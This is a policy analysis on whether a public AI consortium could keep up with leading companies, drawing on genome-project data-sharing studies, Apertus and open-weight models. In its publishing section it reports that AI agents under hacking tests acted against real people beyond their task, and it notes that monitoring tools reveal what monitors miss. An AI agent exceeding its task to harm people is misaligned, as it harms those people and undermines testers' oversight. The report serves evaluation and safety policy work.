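The genome rules worked because two funders with similar aims paid for nearly all the work and could exclude anyone who refused. CGIAR's donors were never as united on patents, and the centres set their own practices within broad limits. An AI consortium could require its staff and grantees to publish, but a company that did not need the consortium's money could ignore the requirement.

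Each rule also depended on a central place to put the results. GenBank and its European and Japanese counterparts copied one another's data every day, so a laboratory had to deposit a sequence only once to make it available everywhere. By 1992 at least 36 journals required authors to deposit their sequences in such databases. Gene banks could impose conditions more easily because they had to send out each sample and could require the recipient to accept the agreement as part of the transaction. Files, including DNA sequences and open model weights, are harder to control once a user has a copy.

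Scientists' own norms also did much to keep results open. The worm researchers had shared unfinished data for years before anyone asked them to, and Rosenthal defended daily release against his own government. But scientists who shared early risked losing credit, since others could analyse their data and publish first. In 2003 the Wellcome Trust held a meeting in Fort Lauderdale to address this. The participants asked producers of large public datasets to release them early, users to acknowledge the producers, and funders to pay for the databases. In most cases they had no formal way to enforce these rules and relied on scientists to embarrass colleagues who broke them.

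## What open release did for later research

The leaders of the Human Genome Project expected free data to lead to more research. The race with Celera later made it possible to test this, because for a year or two some human genes were free for anyone to use while Celera controlled access to others. The economist Williams compared what scientists later did with each group.

### Celera's 1,682 genes

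Williams traced 27,882 human genes through the public records. Of the 1,682 that only Celera had in 2001, the public centres released 1,047 in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Williams mainly compared these Celera genes with 2,851 genes that first became public in 2001.

For each gene, Williams counted the papers on its links to diseases and other traits. Williams also recorded whether scientists had found such a link, and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used the gene. For example, the public project released the gene RAX2 in 2001, a paper linked it to an eye disease in 2004, and by 2009 several laboratories offered a test.

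The table gives each shortfall as a percentage of the average for all 27,882 genes. The last column adjusts for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes | Shortfall | Adjusted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 40% | 15% |
| At least some evidence of a link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | 36% | 35% |
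| Strong evidence of a link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 33% | 21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 38% | 23% |

If Celera's genes had led to papers and tests at the same rate as the public ones, there would have been more than 1,400 extra papers and about 40 extra tests. But adjusting for differences between the two groups of genes matters, because some public laboratories had deliberately started with medically important genes, such as the one for Huntington's disease. The genes left to Celera were less promising on average, and scientists might have neglected them anyway.

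Williams summarises the effect as a reduction of roughly 20 to 30 per cent. That range fairly describes the shortfall in diagnostic tests, but the adjusted shortfall in papers is smaller, and it falls to 12 per cent after also adjusting for each gene's position on the chromosomes.

### What happened when the genes became public

To address the concern about less promising genes, Williams also compared each Celera gene before and after its release. Once a gene was public, scientists published about 0.11 more papers on it per year, a large increase given that the average gene had only 0.24 papers a year. The chance that scientists knew of a link between the gene and some trait rose by 8 percentage points. The number of papers jumped in the first year and stayed higher, so researchers had not simply held back finished papers until Celera's terms lapsed.

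A newly sequenced gene might attract more attention after a year or two even without becoming public. Williams's last comparison avoids this problem by looking only at Celera's genes and comparing those that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. The two groups had attracted similar numbers of papers up to 2000, so the public project does not seem to have sequenced the more promising genes first.

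Papers on the first group increased in 2002 and papers on the second in 2003, after which the two groups received about the same attention. But when the data ended in 2009, scientists still knew of fewer links for the second group. The evidence for this lasting gap is reasonable but not strong, because the gap was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only in 2007 and 2008.

The gap can persist because knowledge accumulates. Suppose that each year scientists find a new link for 4 in every 100 public genes but only 1 in every 100 restricted ones. After two years, genes that were public throughout have 8 links per hundred, and genes that were restricted for the first year have 5. Both groups then gain 4 a year, so the second stays 3 behind until scientists start to run out of links to find. Scientists still make the same discoveries about the second group, but later, which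 also delays any test that depends on them.

### Why licences did not solve the problem

In theory, Celera's control should not have stopped any worthwhile research. A drug company with a good idea for a test could have bought a licence, and both companies would have profited.

The timing of the deal makes this harder. Suppose a test costs $6 million to develop and will earn $10 million. Before starting, the drug company can walk away, so Celera cannot charge more than $4 million. Once the company has spent the $6 million, it would rather pay Celera half the earnings than abandon the test, but then it loses $1 million. A company that expects this will not start. Williams thinks Celera usually negotiated after the discovery. Across chemicals and pharmaceuticals, companies agree only 23 per cent of licences beforehand.

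Negotiating early was also risky, because the drug company would have had to describe its idea to Celera, which developed genetic products itself and could have copied the idea.

Academic scientists did not need a licence for non-commercial work, but many hoped their research would have commercial uses. The terms also confused people. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

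Another, simpler explanation may be that the genes became easier to find, since a gene sequenced by the public project also appeared in the free databases that scientists normally searched. Williams's comparisons cannot separate this effect from the effect of ending Celera's terms. The distinction may not matter much for a consortium, because Celera's ban on passing on the data kept its genes out of those databases.

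### What the Celera study cannot show

Williams's results compare what happened with a world in which Celera sequenced the same genes in 2001 and gave the sequences away, so they do not show that Celera slowed genetics down overall. Without Celera, nobody would have had those sequences until the public project produced them, and without a competitor the project might have done so later than 2003. Getting the genome earlier would have helped research on every gene, while Celera's restrictions affected only 6 per cent of them.

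Williams suggests that a government or charity could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its data, which would have rewarded the company for sequencing without keeping the restrictions. Drug companies were each paying $5 million to $15 million a year for access, so a buyer would have had some idea of the price.

Scientists may also have switched to other genes instead of giving up. If a laboratory drops a Celera gene and studies a public one, the comparison shows fewer papers on Celera genes and more on public ones, even though the total is the same. Surveys of biomedical researchers suggest that this happens to some extent. Some of the measured shortfall is therefore probably research that moved, and the loss to science from that move depends on how much better the abandoned projects would have been than their replacements.

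A study by Fiona Murray and colleagues, which Williams cites, gives some support to the general finding. The chemical company DuPont had restricted the use of certain genetically engineered laboratory mice. The researchers estimate that after the restrictions ended, citations to papers on these mice rose by 20 to 40 per cent compared with papers on other mice.

### Gene patents had little measurable effect

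Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents, by contrast, had on average no important effect on later research or commercial investment. In June 2013, the US Supreme Court had struck down some of Myriad Genetics's claims on genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer, partly because it thought such patents would inhibit innovation. Several briefs in the case cited Williams's work on Celera.

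An American patent application that claims a gene has to list the gene's exact sequence, so Sampat and Williams could match applications to genes. They then counted the papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests for each gene. Patented genes had attracted more research even before anyone patented them, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would have been misleading.

They tried to get around this problem in two ways. First, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. The two groups had received similar attention before the applications. The second method used differences between patent examiners. Suppose one examiner grants 80 per cent of applications and another grants 50 per cent, and the patent office assigns cases to them more or less at random. More of the first examiner's genes will be patented, for reasons unrelated to their promise.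 If patents put researchers off, those genes should receive less research. Neither method showed a sizeable effect, though the second gave less precise estimates.

The two studies are compatible, and a plausible explanation is that a patent and Celera's contract restrict different things. The patent office publishes the patented sequence, so a scientist can read it, share it and start work without signing anything. Patent holders have also very rarely gone to court over human genes. Celera controlled the data themselves by contract, and anyone who wanted to see them had to accept its terms first. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

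An average can also hide individual cases. The drug company Bristol-Myers reportedly abandoned research on more than fifty cancer-related proteins because of conflicts with patent holders. Every gene in the main comparison had been included in a patent application, so the comparison could miss researchers who avoided a gene as soon as somebody applied for a patent on it.

Sampat and Williams conclude that if courts weaken gene patents, companies may turn to contracts or secrecy, which can obstruct research more. Celera relied on contracts after its patent applications had mostly failed. When the Supreme Court restricted patents on diagnostic methods in 2012, one law firm advised its clients to take another look at trade secrets. For the same reason, a consortium that bans patents but makes users sign an agreement to see its data could be worse for later research than one that patents a few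 inventions and publishes everything.

### Public cancer maps and drug companies

After the genome project, publicly available studies mapped the genetic abnormalities found in different cancers. Kao (2023), in *Charted Territory*, estimates that this information increased private investment in clinical trials by 66 per cent. Another version of the study puts the increase at 50 per cent, so the exact size is uncertain, but both versions suggest that drug companies respond strongly to free basic data. This is evidence against the fear that public research will displace private spending. However, the study compares having a map with having none, rather than a free map with one that a company controls, so it does not isolate the effect of openness.

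The increase came disproportionately from established companies that had already tested drugs for related diseases. A map that links a mutation to another cancer gives such a company a reason to test its existing drug against that cancer. Kao also found signs that the maps helped companies make better decisions about their drugs.

Tranchero (2023), in *Finding Diamonds in the Rough*, gives a more general reason to expect this. He argues that in drug development, predictions from large datasets favour companies that already know the field well. Many researchers had thought these predictions would help newcomers, because a company could use them to spot opportunities without that knowledge.

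Open release gives everyone the same data, but some are better able to use them than others, as CGIAR found with its early varieties in Africa. A public AI laboratory should expect large companies to be among those who benefit most from what it releases. That may be acceptable if the aim is to get the results used, but it would disappoint members who paid hoping to help local firms catch up.

### The claim that each dollar returned more than $100

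Supporters of public research often cite a much larger number for the value of the genome project. Battelle (2011), a research institute in Ohio, calculated that the US government's $3.8 billion investment had generated $796 billion of economic output by 2010, or $141 for every dollar after adjusting for inflation. Battelle's update, *Impact of Genomics on the US Economy* (2013), raised the total to $965 billion, or $178 for every dollar.

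Battelle used an input–output model, which tracks money through the economy. The model starts with spending on genome research and the business of companies that use genomics, then adds their suppliers' sales and what all the employees buy with their wages.

The ratio depends heavily on which costs and outputs are counted. The figure of 178 leaves out the $9.1 billion that the government spent on related research after the project. Total output also counts some goods twice, because the price of a test includes the chemicals that its maker bought from a supplier. Economists avoid this by using value added, which is output minus purchases from other firms. In the table, the first two ratios are Battelle's own and the last two come from dividing its other figures. All amounts are in 2012 dollars.

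| What counts as the benefit | Amount | Federal spending counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | $965 billion | $5.4 billion, the genome project only | 178 |
| Total output | $965 billion | $14.5 billion, including later research | 65 |
| Total value added | $462 billion | $14.5 billion | 32 |
| Value added in genomics itself, without suppliers or employees' spending | $117 billion | $14.5 billion | 8 |

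Even the last row is not a return in the ordinary sense. In Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?*, the economist Bruce Weinberg objects that Battelle counted the salaries of the people who sequenced the genome as a benefit, when they were a cost of the project. By this method, a wasteful project that hired twice as many people would have produced more output. Cossins's *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy* reports other critics' objection that the calculation ignored other investment in genomics and so gave the government too much credit.

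Battelle's Martin Grueber replied that the model was the best way to get a broad picture and that the team had not tried to work out what else the money could have done. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation as a measure of economic activity, but not of calling the result a "return on investment". The sponsors also had an interest in a large number. Life Technologies' foundation supported the first report, and a coalition that campaigns for more federal medical research funding supported the second.

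A better estimate would start from the health people gained, as the economist Robert Topel argued in Fierce Biotech's *Report stirs debate over the true impact of the genomics revolution*. The same article mentions an earlier study that found a return of only $2.50 to $3 for each dollar of research. Nobody disputes that the genome project was valuable, but there is no reliable estimate of its return like those for crop research, which are at least meant to measure gains to farmers and consumers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Economic Benefits* still gives the figure of 141 to 1 but notes that the method was questioned.

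### Results that gain most from open release

The Celera study is better evidence for open release than any of these ratios. It suggests that openness helps most when a resource, such as a gene sequence, is an early input to many kinds of later work. The owner of such a resource cannot think of all its uses, and many of them are too small to justify a negotiation.

Suppose a dataset could support 900 small projects worth $20,000 each and 100 large ones worth $1 million each, and that agreeing a licence costs $50,000 in lawyers' time. Even if the owner charges nothing for the licence itself, only the large projects can go ahead. The small projects, worth $18 million in total, are lost. Open release saves them at little cost to the owner, who would have earned nothing from them.

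The case for open release is weaker when a result is nearly a finished product and one company must spend heavily to complete it. That company may want a period of exclusivity, as seed companies do when they take on a CGIAR maize hybrid. In an AI consortium, test cases and records of model failures would be more like gene sequences, while a specialised model that a firm still had to turn into a medical product would be more like the hybrid.

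## Whether a public consortium could keep up with the leading AI companies

A public AI laboratory would work alongside companies that spend far more than CGIAR or the Human Genome Project ever did. The table gives rough amounts in 2026 dollars, with euros converted at $1.15.

| Spending | Period | 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| CGIAR, all centres | 2024 | $1.1 billion |
| Human Genome Project, US government's share | Whole project | $8 billion |
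| Proposed European "CERN for AI" | Each of its first three years | $12–14 billion |
| OpenAI, final training runs | 2024 | $0.5 billion |
| OpenAI, all research computing | 2024 | $5.3 billion |
| Anthropic, all computing | A year at the rate of July–September 2026 | Nearly $40 billion |
| Microsoft, planned infrastructure | 2025 | $82 billion |

The OpenAI figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. The Anthropic figure comes from Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At Anthropic's present rate of spending, the amount the United States spent on the entire Human Genome Project would pay for about ten weeks of computing, and CGIAR's yearly budget would pay for about ten days. Anthropic spends some of its money on running models for paying customers, which a research laboratory would not have to do on that scale.

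Training a single model costs much less than these totals suggest. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. A consortium with the genome project's budget could afford several such runs. But final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating training data, and a consortium would have to do some of this work too.

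### A target that moves

The Human Genome Project had a finite genome to sequence, so cheaper sequencing brought it closer to completion. AI companies use cheaper computing to train larger models, so a competitor that does not scale up too falls further behind. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Suppose governments plan a laboratory with enough computing power to train today's largest model, and it opens t years later. If the computing power used for the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, the largest run will by then need g<sup>t</sup> times what they planned for.

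| Time from plan to opening | Frontier doubles yearly | Frontier triples yearly | Frontier grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 3.8 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 9 times | 25 times |
| 4 years | 16 times | 81 times | 625 times |

The largest number in the table is unrealistic, because companies will probably run out of money before they can grow that much. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would pass $10 trillion a year in four years, about a third of what the American economy produces. But even if the frontier only doubles each year, a laboratory designed to match today's frontier will be 16 times too small if it takes four years to open.

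Governments can move faster than that. EuroHPC, the EU body that buys supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend the same legal form for the laboratory they propose, because a treaty organisation like CERN takes years to set up. The founders could also avoid most of the penalty for delay by waiting until opening day to choose their chips.

A public consortium would still need a growing budget. Contributions to CGIAR grew about 48-fold in 52 years, whereas Anthropic's yearly spending on computing has grown about 90-fold since 2023. Even maintaining the same computing capacity would be expensive, because AI chips last about four years on average. Petropoulos and colleagues set aside about 25 billion euros for data centres, so replacing them every four years would cost over 6 billion euros a year. They note that CERN's members commit to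 at least seven years of funding. A similar commitment would cover one replacement, but nobody could predict how much computing power the consortium would need by then.

### What Switzerland built with public money

The most informative public project so far is Apertus, a family of language models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The first models came out in September 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the models as fully open. The team publishes the training data, code and methods as well as the weights, along with a charter of the principles that guide the models' behaviour.

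EPFL AI Center's *Apertus* reports that the supercomputing centre gave the project and related research more than 10 million chip-hours on its machine, Alps. The board that supervises the federal universities also contributed. Assuming a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, rather than the centre's own cost, the computing would be worth $20 million to $30 million.

A standard rule of thumb makes it possible to compare Apertus with the frontier. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each of the model's weights and each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion weights and read 15 trillion tokens:

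6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 80 times as many as Apertus. At fivefold growth a year, the computation used in the largest training runs takes about 2.7 years to grow 80-fold. Grok 4 also came out two months before Apertus, so Apertus was nearly three years behind in computing power. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that it was about two years behind the best American models in ability (Ibrahim 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The gap in ability may be smaller because developers keep learning to get more out of the same computation.

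Training Apertus on a public supercomputer created extra work, some of which a company with a data centre built for AI would have avoided. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) explains that Alps also serves other users, such as climate and weather researchers. When the Apertus team checked which websites had opted out of AI training, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. Blocking the centre's addresses would have cut off its other scientists too. Preparing the training text slowed the shared storage system, and the centre's engineers had to write new code for part of the model before it would run. They solved these problems, and training the largest model took about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours.

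### How people use Apertus

The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, which can take in images and sound and follows instructions better. Xu and colleagues report that the smaller of the two models, with 8 billion weights, beats other fully open models of its class on tests of knowledge and instruction-following. But they say fully open models still trail models whose developers publish only the weights. One reason is that Apertus uses only openly available data and leaves out websites that object, even if they objected after the data was collected.

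By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. The team knew of at least 70 organisations or projects using it and over a hundred versions that others had adapted. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate confidential government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. CSCS (2026) also describes a newsroom in Basel that uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, found version 1.5 better but had not yet used Apertus for clients, because its answers were not always faithful to the sources it was given.

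The team also learned about its users slowly. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, reports that researchers first got direct feedback from real-world use in September 2026, a year after the first release, through a Swiss company's chatbot. A company with its own chatbot gets such feedback every day. A consortium that published a model without running a service would miss an important source of information about the model's faults.

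Apertus shows that public institutions can train a useful model cheaply, but it is a poor test of whether they could reach the frontier, because the team did not try to. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says competing with private frontier models is not the aim. SATW's *Compliant by design* stresses another purpose, training specialists, since few students elsewhere get to work on a modern AI model. Version 2.0 of Apertus is due in 2027.

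### Other public efforts

The EU has spread its money across many institutions. OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, brings together about 20 universities, companies and computing centres to build open models for European languages. Its budget is 37.4 million euros over three years, about what Anthropic now spends on computing in ten hours. RAISE, a scheme to pool computing power, data and researchers for AI in science, started as a pilot in November 2025 with 107 million euros. It is more like a network of existing institutions than a laboratory.

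The planned gigafactories are far larger. They would cost around 30 billion euros, including the expected private money, which is roughly what Petropoulos and colleagues want for a single laboratory. But the money could be split among as many as seven sites, leaving an average of little more than 4 billion euros each, and the sites would not necessarily work on the same model. Europe may therefore spend enough to fund a large laboratory without creating one.

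Singapore's SEA-LION project takes a cheaper approach by adapting models that others have trained, including Apertus, to Southeast Asian languages. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that they chose Apertus because researchers can find out exactly what data it was trained on. Public projects can therefore build on one another's work without a shared budget. In September 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, announced a summit of open-source model builders on global collaboration.

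### Starting from an open-weight model

A consortium could follow Singapore's example with a much stronger model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka matched each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

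The lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and another 29 days had passed by the time of Raschka's comparison. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, so the lag has gone up and down without closing.

Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. Even a ten-month lag is much shorter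 than Apertus's two years, and the consortium would not have to pay for the original training.

A public consortium would still need large computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), which take up 3,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A chip like those in Alps has about 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 32 chips, and more in practice to leave memory for the computation. Alps has 10,752 such chips, enough for a few hundred copies. A small team could instead pay Moonshot to run the model. At the launch price of $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), a test that generated a billion tokens would cost about $10,000, plus a charge for input tokens.

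Adapting a model also takes time. If a model was two months behind the leading ones when it came out, and the consortium spent six months making it safer, the safer version would be eight months behind when it was released. The consortium would then have to start again with a newer model, so methods it could apply automatically to each new model would be worth more than careful changes to one.

Relying on companies for open weights is also risky, because Moonshot and Amazon can stop publishing them whenever they like. The weights also do not show what data a model learned from, so researchers who want to trace a fault back to its training need a fully open model such as Apertus. Some governments might refuse to build on a Chinese model. By Raschka's figures, choosing the best American one instead would currently put them about three months further behind.

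### Pay, purchasing and national shares

A consortium that trained its own models would have to compete with companies for staff. Epoch AI found in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, energy for 2 to 6 per cent, and hardware for most of the rest. The consortium would therefore need to budget for salaries above civil-service levels as well as for chips.

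EuroHPC shows how a public body can struggle to hire. In 2023 it recruited only 21 more people, bringing its staff to 36. It blamed a shortage of administrators and of specialists with rare skills. Petropoulos and colleagues add that it had voluntarily adopted restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements, although its legal form allowed more freedom. They contrast the EU's AI Office, which struggled to attract well-known scientists, with the British government's AI safety institute, which quickly overcame bureaucratic obstacles. Both are public bodies, so the difference probably comes from their hiring rules.

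Some people will also accept lower pay for work they want to do. The Apertus project gave its more than a hundred contributors, most of them at universities, a chance to train a large model and publish everything about it. Offering that chance helps a public laboratory recruit, though probably less so with experienced engineers who already train large models at companies.

Governments would also want some of their money back as contracts. European Space Agency (ESA) rules require it to place contracts in each member country roughly in proportion to what that country pays. Such a rule would be hard to follow for AI because the European laboratory would spend 70 to 80 per cent of its first budget on data centres. Much of that money would go to the few firms that make advanced chips, mostly outside Europe. Members could compete only for construction, power supply, research grants and the data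 centre sites. The easiest way to satisfy them would be to build several small data centres instead of one big one, which would make it harder to train a large model.

Petropoulos and colleagues recognise the risk that countries will favour projects that help their own industries. They would let members' representatives set the strategy but keep them out of daily decisions, citing ESA as a model. But ESA's contracts are a reason for caution, because a rule on each country's share of contracts is itself a strategic decision and can influence every later purchase. An AI consortium would do better to promise each member a share of computing time, which it can divide without moving a data centre.

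### How far pooling and falling costs would help

Existing public supercomputers could handle larger training runs than they have so far. If Switzerland's Alps spent a year only on training a model, it would provide about 94 million chip-hours, nearly 16 times what the largest Apertus model took. At the same efficiency, that is about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a fifth of the figure for Grok 4, so five such machines could match that run in a year. But they would only be matching a model released in July 2025, and climate researchers, chemists and everyone else would have to give up their computing time. Apertus's share of Alps is already debated.

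Pooled purchasing might help more, because a consortium ordering for twenty governments could negotiate better prices than any of them could alone. Petropoulos and colleagues also expect data-centre firms to offer favourable long-term terms in return for a public partnership. But a discount would not make up for a budget several times smaller than a leading company's.

The best argument that a consortium could keep up is that followers spend less. Epoch AI points out that if most of a company's research computing goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer could repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. On OpenAI's figures for 2024, the saving could be as much as 90%. This assumes that the findings become public, and companies have good reason to keep them secret. Open-weight developers do seem to learn them within months, but a consortium that relied on this would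 always be behind the leading companies.

Using AI is also becoming much cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, faster than the cost of DNA sequencing ever fell. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two years.

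Sceptics reply that companies benefit from the same fall in costs. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, says open models are in "perpetual catch-up", making a task very cheap once they can do it while the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed laboratories may pull further ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback.

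Both sides are right about different goals. A consortium that wants a fixed ability, such as translating government documents well, benefits from falling prices, and waiting a year may save it more money than any negotiation. A consortium that wants the best model in the world gains little from falling prices, because its competitors can spend the same savings on improving their own models. The sceptics' case against a public frontier laboratory is therefore strong, but it does not apply to most other uses of the money.

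### Which tasks need a frontier model

Some safety work can use older or smaller models, and some needs access to the newest ones without requiring the consortium to own them.

| Task | Model needed |
|---|---|
| Writing tests and recording AI accidents | Any model that staff can question |
| Tracing how training data affects behaviour | A fully open model such as Apertus |
| Studying the inside of a very capable model | A recent open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro |
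| Translation and search for public services | A small or medium open model |
| Finding dangerous new abilities before release | The newest model, through an agreement with its developer |
| Testing whether a company's safeguards work | The company's own model and safeguards |
| Giving scientists the best AI available | A frontier model, bought or built |

Most of these tasks would not require a public frontier model, and for two of them, having one would not be enough. A laboratory that trained its own excellent model would learn whether that model was dangerous, but it would still need a company's permission to examine the company's next one. The money might do more good if governments spent it on testing staff and legally required companies to provide access to new models.

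A public consortium would find it hardest to keep up in research on problems that appear only in very capable models. If a new kind of deception first appears in a closed model, and open-weight models take four to ten months to catch up, public researchers without access to the closed model will start that much later than the company. Their work may still help with the next generation, but it will come too late for the model people are already using. An access agreement with the company could remove the delay at far less cost than building a frontier laboratory, though the company could withdraw unless the law prevented it.

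## Which safety results can be shared and who would adopt them

A public consortium could do useful safety research without training a frontier model, but it would have to decide which results to publish and get AI companies to use them. CGIAR also depended on others to adopt its work, but most of the adopters were governments that wanted better crops.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Once a laboratory releases an open model, it cannot recall the model or stop people from altering it. CGIAR and the genome project could not recall what they gave away either, but people could do little harm with a wheat variety or a gene sequence. Someone who alters a capable AI model may be able to use it to break into a hospital's computers. The risk of publishing a result therefore depends on how much harm an altered copy could do, which varies widely among the things a safety laboratory would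 make.

| Output | What others gain | What could go wrong | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing software and procedures | Testers can compare results and avoid writing their own | Very little | Publish at once |
| Test questions | Outsiders can check a developer's results | Developers train on the answers, and questions about weapons may teach an attacker | Publish examples and share the rest with trusted testers |
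| Tools for monitoring a model or studying its inner workings | Developers can catch bad behaviour and look for its cause | Attackers learn what a monitor misses | Publish the tools, but fix known blind spots before describing them |
| Training methods | Every developer can build safer models | The method may also make models more capable | Review each one first |
| Records of accidents | Others can avoid the same mistake | Someone copies the accident on purpose | Publish once the weakness is fixed |
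| A safe model with open weights | Anyone can run, study and adapt it | Users remove the safeguards | Publish if equally capable open models already exist |

Government institutes already follow some of these policies. Canada's AI Safety Institute argues that testers should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but should withhold hazardous data on weapons and hacking, and details of how to get round a model's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises the argument in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Withholding the data makes misuse harder and stops developers from training on the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test. A consortium could help by letting several countries' institutes hold the same secret questions and check one another's results.

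AISI also reported in August 2026 that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had acted against real people, which was not part of their task. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. Other testers can copy these changes at little risk to anyone. A company has more reason to keep such an accident quiet because it could lose customers.

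### Open weights or supervised access

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because many people look for faults and the repairs are often simple. A fault in an AI model, however, can take long research to correct, and the developer cannot make people replace their old copies. An attacker can also retrain a copy to give it new abilities. Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level where the most extreme risks begin.

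They also accepted that open models have large benefits. Outsiders can inspect them, many more people can improve them, and they reduce the control that a few companies have over the technology. Another benefit is that nobody can cut off a researcher who has already downloaded a model's weights. This became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked leading AI companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI got its access back after 17 days.

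The danger a new open model adds also depends on what people can already download. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A consortium that published a model two years behind the frontier, as Apertus was, would probably give attackers nothing new. It would not stop them either, because they could download a stronger model with weaker safeguards. The consortium's model would mainly help honest users who want a model they can examine and trust.

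A consortium could therefore publish weights fairly freely while its models were weaker than other open ones, and become much more careful if its models became stronger than the others. It would have to compare each dangerous ability separately, since a model that is mediocre at programming could be unusually good at virology.

A consortium can still share models that are too risky to publish if it supervises access to them. Seger and colleagues suggest letting people use a model over a network, giving researchers and auditors deeper access, and widening the group of users in stages. For example, a university team could study the weights on the consortium's computers without being able to copy them. The consortium could cut off anyone who misused the model and fix a fault for every user at once.

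The drawback is that researchers have to apply and someone has to approve each application. The Celera study suggests that even fairly mild conditions can put researchers off, and a student with a small idea may not bother to fill in the forms. Member governments would also argue about whose researchers qualified. These problems are worth accepting for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but not for harmless test questions.

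### Ten developers and one weak link

Safety research may go unused even when it is free and works. An AI company that adopts a safety method may end up with a slower or more expensive product and lose customers to a competitor that skips the method, while most of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product. Free semi-dwarf wheat seed, by contrast, spread quickly where it suited the land, because the farmers who planted it got bigger harvests.

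For some dangers, protection is a weakest-link good, meaning that the least careful developer determines the level of protection for everyone. If n developers each independently adopt a method with probability p, the chance that all adopt it is p<sup>n</sup>. For ten developers who are each 90 per cent likely to adopt it, this is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent.

| Chance that each developer adopts | All 5 adopt | All 10 adopt | All 20 adopt |
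|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

When a model's weights are open, keeping its safeguards in place depends on many more people, because anyone who adapts the model can drop them. If a hundred people adapt it and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the safeguards, the chance that all hundred keep them is about one in 38,000.

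Developers do not decide independently. Suppose that all ten would obey a law requiring the method, and that the law has a 90 per cent chance of passing. The chance that all ten adopt the method is then at least 90 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if each independently had a 90 per cent chance of adopting it. A common rule is therefore worth much more than persuading ten companies separately.

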